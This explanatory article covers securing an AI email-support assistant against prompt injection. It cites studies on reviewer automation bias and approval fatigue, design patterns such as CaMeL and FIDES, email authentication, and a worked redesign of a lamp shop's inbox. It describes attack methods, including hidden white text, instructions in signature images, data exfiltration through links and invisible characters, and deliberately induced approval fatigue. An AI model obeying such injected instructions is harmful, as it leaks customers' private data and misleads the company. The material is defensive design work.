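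Health workers seem more reluctant to use drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such drafts, found low use in live trials and a nearly universal need for editing. The difference from Alibaba could reflect the quality of the drafts, the higher stakes or the time available, but the studies can't separate these causes.

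Even people who read carefully can trust a suggestion too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

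Support staff might do better or worse, since judging a mammogram is very different from checking a reply about a parcel. The radiologists also saw a wrong suggestion in almost a third of the later cases, far more often than an employee would see a hostile draft. Still, experience reduced the bias in the experiment but did not remove it.

These studies measured how often people use suggestions or how well they detect innocent mistakes, and none tested hostile emails. An attacker has a reason to make the assistant write a draft that looks normal, so employees may detect a smaller share of attacks than of innocent mistakes.

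### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company receives 2,000 emails a day and one in 1,000 is hostile. The model obeys 1% of the hostile emails, and the employee who reviews the drafts misses half of the results. The expected number of bad replies a year is

2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 365 ≈ 3.7.

The first two numbers give two hostile emails a day. The model turns about seven of them a year into hostile drafts, and the employee misses half of those, which then reach a customer or the attacker. All four numbers are invented for illustration, and the employee's miss rate is the hardest to estimate.

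How often the model obeys instructions in hostile emails can change the result most. If an attacker finds wording that works half the time, and all the hostile emails use it, the company sends about 180 bad replies a year instead of 3.7, even with an employee catching half of the bad drafts. If the employee stopped reading drafts altogether, the original figure would only double, to 7.3.

By the same calculation, staff would review 730,000 drafts a year to find about seven hostile ones, or one every 50 days, so their attention is likely to fade. At 20 seconds a draft, the work would take 11 hours a day. Staff would also be looking for ordinary errors, which are probably far more common, so the company might find the review worthwhile even if nobody ever attacked.

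Bad replies also differ greatly in how much harm they do, from one with a strange signature to one with a list of customers. The employee will miss some kinds more often than others, and may miss the most harmful ones most often, because a stranger's address looks more normal in a reply than a strange signature does.

### When approval is worth its cost

Critics of approval point to the problems that arise when software asks for it too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information for an informed decision, and a few reports involved both problems. Incident reports can't show how often approval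 works, because nobody reports an accident that a refusal prevented.

A long record of approvals is poor evidence that an administrator can safely let an assistant send replies without review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Staff who have approved 500 drafts in a row, for example, may have stopped reading after the first 50.

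Reviewing drafts can also take time without saving any. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live trial, covering 10,679 replies to patients, in which access to AI drafts increased the time doctors spent reading but did not change the time they spent replying. At the New York health system, the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, so staff had unnecessary drafts to look at.

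Defenders of approval can accept all this and propose asking employees to approve fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate. Program code first blocks forbidden actions, then allows harmless ones automatically, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can reverse them. The assistant could look up Nora's parcel without approval, but it would need approval for a large refund because the shop may not get the money back.

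Asking for approval less often helps only if the rules exempt the right actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who became more likely to click "approve" with every request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the software never asked, 35% when it always asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Under the last policy, most successful attacks used actions that the software no longer asked about. The ranking of the policies changed with how quickly approvers were assumed to tire, so these results don't establish that selective approval is best.

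An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by making the agent send one request after another. In the same simulations, this worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on the number of requests. If one email sets off a burst of requests, a help desk should treat that as a reason to stop the assistant rather than have the employee work through them.

Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies one method that is said to combine strong security with little reviewer fatigue. Software estimates the risk of each action and asks a person about only the risky ones. The paper found no live product that used this method. The method also depends on a reliable risk estimate, and a model that has read the hostile email may not give one.

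The critics are right that employees approving routine replies are unlikely to stay alert, because hostile drafts are so rare. Approval is more useful for actions that an employee sees a few times a week and can check against a record, such as changing the delivery address on an expensive order.

### Approval tied to a capability

A company also has to decide what triggers a request for approval. The simplest rule names a tool, for example "ask before using the email tool". It would have stopped the agent in PipeLeak, but not Superhuman's assistant, which could leak emails by opening a web page. An administrator who writes rules for each tool has to foresee every way that tool could send data out.

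A rule can instead name a capability, such as sending data outside the company, so that it covers emails, requests to web pages and form submissions alike. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, each tool has a label for its effect, such as reading, deleting, sending, paying or using the network. A tool without a full description always needs approval, so adding a new tool doesn't create an unnoticed way to send data out.

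Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds on the capability, an older idea from operating systems. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The holder can pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. An employee who may issue refunds up to €100 could give the assistant a token for refunds up to €20, and no email could raise that limit.

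In Tallam's design, program code also tracks what the agent has already done, because sending a message outside may be harmless at the start of a task but dangerous after the agent has read confidential records. The code can then forbid the message or refer it to a person. Tallam measured the part of the system that makes these decisions, but left a full test with a live agent for later work.

A support desk can't require special approval for all outgoing data, because every reply contains some. The lamp shop could require it only when a reply goes to someone other than the sender or uses a record that isn't the sender's. Nora's tracking details would then go through normal review. A draft with another customer's address would trigger a separate approval request naming both customers, and these requests would be rare enough that the employee would read them.

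The available evidence on how people use broad permission categories is discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which kinds of consequence an agent could cause freely, which it had to ask about and which it could never cause. Their rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than a design that relied on people's decisions during the task. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran under these rules, people had approved 133 when the software asked them. These figures don't measure what share of all requests people approved, and the unwanted actions went beyond the user's task but did not necessarily involve an attack.

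Three of the study's categories contained both necessary and unwanted actions, so allowing a whole category let through unwanted actions and forbidding it blocked necessary ones. "Sending data outside" has the same problem at the lamp shop because it covers both Nora's tracking number and a stranger's address. The request therefore has to show which data would be sent, whose they are and who would receive them.

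## Designing a support inbox that limits what a hostile message can do

The lamp shop's employees would have fewer risky drafts to judge if the assistant could not get a stranger's address while answering Nora. Ordinary software can enforce this limit even if a hostile email completely controls the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that work this way.

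In "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organisations doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, but they think an agent with one narrow job can be. Their guiding rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This includes harm through the model's output, since a reply can contain private data or a malicious link.

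### Designs that restrict the model after it reads a message

In the simplest design, the action selector, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. The paper's example is a customer-service chatbot that can send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the settings page for passwords or payment details. A hostile message can make the model choose the wrong action, but the company has already decided that every action on the list is safe. A customer whose question doesn't fit the list gets no useful answer.

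In the plan-then-execute design, an assistant lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If an employee asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Willison proposed the dual-model design in April 2023. One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. The second model's answers go into named variables, which the planning model can refer to without seeing their content. When a tool needs the content, an ordinary program inserts it.

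A related design gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which is allowed to return only a number or a yes-or-no answer. A sales manager could use it to find which of the month's leads look most promising. Each copy would score one lead, and ordinary code would sort the scores. A hostile message could raise its own lead's score, but it could not lower another lead's score or trigger the email tool.

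Context minimisation removes the customer's message from the prompt once it is no longer needed. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request. The model writes its answer from the query's results alone, without the text about the discount in its prompt.

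### A furniture shop's chatbot and an office email assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these designs to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They first consider a classifier that refuses questions unrelated to furniture. An attacker can get past it by combining a furniture question with an unrelated one, because the classifier makes one decision for the whole message. A stricter version uses embeddings, like those in the ticket search, to compare each message with a list of approved requests, and carries out an approved request if the message is similar enough to it. An attacker can still distort the comparison, but can only trigger another approved request.

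A simpler measure in the same example is more valuable to a support desk. The software can block the model's access to all other customers' data for the whole session, or ask for the customer's login details when the model tries to act on an order. Blocking that access would have stopped the theft of Salesforce records in Zenity's demonstration, regardless of what the emails contained.

The paper's email assistant works for an employee, whose requests it can trust, but it also reads messages from outsiders. The researchers find weaknesses in each design they consider. An employee who approves every reply may miss data that the assistant has encoded in non-printing characters. A fixed plan stops a hostile email from adding steps, but if the employee is replying to the attacker, the email can still make the assistant use a planned search to find sensitive information and include it in the reply.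 If the work is split between two models, the attacker may still control the draft written by the model that reads the email.

A support inbox is vulnerable because the person making the request may be the attacker, and the answer goes to that person by email. But a support assistant has an advantage over an office assistant, which needs a new plan for every request. The support assistant's trusted instruction is always to draft a reply to the incoming email, so a programmer can write the plan once and test it.

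### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, fixes a flaw in the dual-model design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the flaw with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder. The planning model never reads the email, but the other model does, and an instruction injected into the email can make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The reminder then goes to the attacker.

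CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address. The program requires an answer in the form of an email address.
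4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable. Because the address came from the email, it counts as untrusted too.
5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, it runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the action, the recipient and the labels. If the address is one that the user trusts, the email goes out. If not, the software can ask the user.

An injected instruction can therefore change the address in the variable, but it can't add a step to the program or bypass the policy's check on the new address. The second model can also be small enough to run on the company's own computers, so a support desk could avoid sending customers' emails to the provider of the planning model.

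CaMeL's developers say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users approve requests carelessly when a policy often asks for permission. The labels also don't show whether a statement is true. If the email gives the wrong time for the meeting and the program copies it into the reminder, the policy still allows the reminder to be sent to Bob.

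### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that also labels data and checks each action in program code. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and information drawn from two confidential records may go only to people allowed to read both.

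Suppose Nora, Sam and his colleague may read Nora's order, while another customer, Sam and his colleague may read that customer's order. For a draft that uses both records, the permitted readers are

{Nora, Sam, colleague} ∩ {other customer, Sam, colleague} = {Sam, colleague}.

Nora isn't in the result, so the program blocks the reply to her, however persuasive the added sentence was. A separate rule allows actions with consequences, such as changing an order, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.

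FIDES hides untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planning model can inspect a variable when it needs its contents. The software then treats everything the planning model does next as untrusted and blocks actions with consequences. To avoid this restriction, the planning model can have a separate model answer a question about the text with yes or no, or with an item from a fixed list. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from eight items carries at most three. That is too little for an attacker to write an instruction, so the company may decide to let such answers guide an action.

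This option is useful for support, where the next step depends on what the customer wants. One model can classify Nora's email as "late parcel", and the software can continue from that label without passing her words to the planning model.

### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack and how many attacks succeeded in separate tests. The averages weight the four kinds of task equally. All agents used GPT-4o.

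| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

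FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. But an ordinary agent without checks completed far more tasks than either. FIDES is meant to block some of the tasks it failed to complete. For example, many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The zeros in the last column exclude attacks that only changed the wording of a message. Costa and colleagues didn't count these because they neither changed the agent's course of action nor revealed confidential data. A support desk can't ignore them, because a false statement in a reply may be what the attacker wants.

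Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30% for systems such as FIDES and CaMeL in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They consider the usual comparison unfair because, in practice, an agent without such checks would have to ask a person before taking risky actions. They therefore also count how often an agent needs approval. Their system, Prudentia, tells FIDES's planning model about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut requests for approval by up to a factor of 1.9. The researchers tested it without attacks and assumed that people would approve every request.

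Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a whole email instead of approving each action that follows from it. An email that lists ten tasks then needs only one decision. This would be risky at a support desk, because an employee who vouches for Nora's email would also vouch for any white text hidden in it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to CaMeL that runs before the agent uses any tool. The check converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and tests each path against rules. For instance, the lamp shop might require the assistant to confirm a sender's identity before changing a delivery address. If a path breaks this rule, the software reports that path and the planning model tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

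A plan that passes every check is only as safe as the rules it was checked against. *SPA* (2026), which presents another system of this kind, points out that if developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Longer plans require more policy writing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for an agent that operates a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. A support inbox needs only a handful of steps, so a few policies could be enough.

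### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

Limiting the assistant to the sender's records works only if the shop knows who the sender is. Three standards help a receiving mail server detect forged addresses.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether a message came from one of them. However, SPF checks the return address that mail servers use during delivery, which can differ from the "From" address the employee sees.

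With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature to the message. The receiving server fetches the matching key from the signing domain's DNS records and uses it to check whether anyone has changed the signed parts. But the signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line.

To pass DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), a message must have a domain in its visible "From" address that matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The "From" domain's owner also publishes a request for how receivers should handle messages that fail, such as rejecting them or treating them as spam.

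A message that passes DMARC comes from the domain it claims, but that is little evidence of who wrote it. If Nora uses a large mail provider, the shop depends on that provider to stop other users from sending mail under her name. An attacker can also register a domain that resembles a real one and set up all three standards correctly. A DKIM signature covers selected header fields and the body of the email, including any sentence in white type. If the attacker wrote that sentence, the signature only shows that nobody has altered it since.

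Costa and colleagues mention DMARC as a possible basis for trusting sender addresses. A support inbox could label the sender's address as trusted when a message passes DMARC, and keep the subject, body and attachments untrusted. Some honest customers' messages will fail the check, because forwarding can break SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM. Those messages can go to an employee.

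### Rebuilding the lamp shop's inbox

The shop can redesign the process that began with Nora's question about order 1182. Each measure has a drawback and blocks some attacks but not others.

A program can **strip hidden content**, meaning text that the employee's screen wouldn't show, so that the employee and the model read nearly the same message. The program has to interpret the email's formatting correctly, and it will sometimes delete harmless text, such as the preview line in a newsletter.

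Visible instructions still get through, and so can instructions inside images. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in the logo of an email signature, where a text scanner cannot read them. The attack needs a tool that decodes the image. On a test system with such a tool, it succeeded every time without a defence and 62.5% of the time against a keyword scanner. Labelling all decoded text as untrusted and blocking sensitive actions that depended on it reduced the success rate to zero, although the researchers designed both the attack and the defence. The lamp shop has no reason to decode logos, and an employee can look at photos of damaged lamps.

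In one design, a model without tools reads the email and fills in a short form with fixed fields. The software lets the model output only permitted values.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Order number | Four digits, or none |
| Reason for writing | Late parcel, return, damage, new address, product question, other |
| Refund requested | Yes, no or unclear |

The form has no field for the sentence asking for another customer's address, so that sentence isn't passed on. An attacker can still make the model enter the wrong reason or someone else's order number. The form also leaves out other details, such as the fact that Nora leaves on holiday on Thursday.

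A free-text summary field would preserve such details, but it could also carry an injected instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show this with a medical chatbot that removes the patient's message but keeps the model's own summary of the symptoms. An injection can survive in that summary, but not in a form without free text.

**The assistant can look up only the verified sender's records.** If the message passes DMARC and the sender's address matches a customer in the CRM, program code opens a database connection that can return only that customer's records. The lookup tool doesn't accept a name, so the model can't request someone else's data. This follows Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' advice that an agent should never have wider access than its user. The same limit applies to old tickets.

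If the form contains order 1183, which belongs to another customer, the lookup finds nothing. The assistant should give the same answer whether or not the order exists, because otherwise an attacker could find out which order numbers are real by trying them and comparing the replies. FIDES wouldn't prevent this leak, since its guarantee covers the data an agent sends but not what outsiders infer from its behaviour.

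The measure is inconvenient for customers who write from an unfamiliar address, such as Nora when she writes from work. They can log in to the shop's website, or an employee can help them. An attacker who is also a customer can still get his own records, which he is entitled to see.

**Compute refunds by rule.** The email can request a refund, but program code decides whether to grant it and how much to pay. For a parcel that the carrier still hasn't delivered ten days after the promised date, the rule might be

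refund = price paid − refunds already made.

Both amounts come from the payment record, and the money goes back to the card or account that paid for the order, so a message can't set the amount or redirect the payment. Someone has to maintain the rules, and customers with unusual but fair requests have to wait for an employee. A customer who lies about a cracked lamp can still get money if the shop pays small claims without proof.

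**The drafting model should receive only what the reply requires.** The model can answer an email about a late parcel using the form, Nora's order and the shop's policy, without seeing her original message, so an injected sentence in that message can't directly influence the wording. The reply may sound impersonal and won't mention her holiday.

To answer a product question, the model has to read the customer's own words. The shop can limit the risk by giving it public help articles but no customer records. An attacker could still make it write something false or rude, but it would have no private data to reveal. Some emails, such as a long complaint about two orders, require the model to see both the full message and customer records. If it receives only the sender's records, it can't reveal another customer's data, but an employee should still check what the draft promises.

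**Code sets the reply address.** The software sends the reply only to the customer's verified address in the CRM and ignores the email's "Reply-To" line, where a sender can name a different address for answers. This prevents the assistant from copying in an outsider or sending the answer elsewhere. A customer who wants her husband to have a copy has to forward it herself. A hostile message can still affect the text of the reply.

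**Restricting links and images.** The model can insert a placeholder such as "tracking link for this order", and program code fills in the address. The software deletes every other link, blocks outside images when displaying the draft, and removes non-printing characters that could hide data. This blocks the route that ForcedLeak used and makes it harder to send customers to a fraudulent website. The shop has to add each useful outside page, such as a manufacturer's manual, to its list of allowed links. A false phone number or a web address spelled out in words can still get through unless the software checks for those too.

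**The software logs which records each draft used.** For every draft, it saves the message's ID, the result of the sender check, the completed form, the records and articles it fetched, and the name of the employee who approved the reply. The log lets the shop find out whose data a bad reply contained, though it doesn't stop an attack. Tallam traces the idea to a classic principle of computer security, that a system which can't prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. He recommends logs that reveal any later tampering.

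The software can also use the log to trigger a simple alarm. If a draft uses records from two customers, the lookup rule has failed, and the software can stop the assistant without judging the wording of the email or the draft. But the log is another store of sensitive information. The shop can limit what it holds by saving record numbers instead of the records and by deleting old entries.

### When a thief writes from Nora's account

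If a thief takes over Nora's mailbox, his emails pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they come from her account. The lookup then gives the assistant Nora's records, as designed, and the thief can read the reply in her inbox. The redesigned support inbox doesn't protect Nora's data in this case, but it keeps the thief from getting other customers' data.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The lamp shop can apply this by accepting a verified email address as enough for some requests but not others. For example, the assistant can tell the sender that the parcel is at a depot, but it doesn't need to include the full delivery address, because the real Nora already knows it.

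Changing the address on an order that hasn't shipped needs stronger proof. Emailing a confirmation link would be useless, because a thief with access to the customer's email would receive it. The shop could require a login with a code sent to the phone number it already has, and wait a day before accepting a change to that number. It could also pay refunds only to the original card, so that a thief couldn't collect them. These steps annoy customers who have lost their phones, and an employee will have to verify those customers' identity another way.

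### Meta's Rule of Two

A company without time to design all this may prefer a simple test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) lists three properties an agent can have: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until software can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" must check its actions.

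Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but widened the last property to cover making changes as well as communicating. The rule therefore also applies to an assistant that cancels an order without revealing any data.

Meta explains the choices with an imaginary email assistant. Its designer can let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep private data from it, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A support desk has to accept messages from strangers, so it can't use the first option, but it can use the other two. The lamp shop could run one assistant that answers general questions by itself from public articles, and another that uses customer records but needs an employee to approve its replies.

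The rule is easy to remember, but it can make a design seem safer than it is. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's article, describes a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But an assistant without access to private data can still send customers a false returns policy or a thief's phone number in the company's name. Meta's text does say that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

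The rule also considers only whether an assistant has each property, not to what extent. It treats an assistant that can read one verified customer's order the same as one that can search the whole CRM, because both have access to private data. If the lamp shop's rebuilt inbox sent replies about late parcels automatically, it would still have all three properties, because it would read strangers' emails, use private records and send mail. It is open to interpretation whether the inbox's code would count as a "reliable means of validation". The code can guarantee that a reply contains no other customer's records and goes only to the verified address, but it can't guarantee that every sentence is true.
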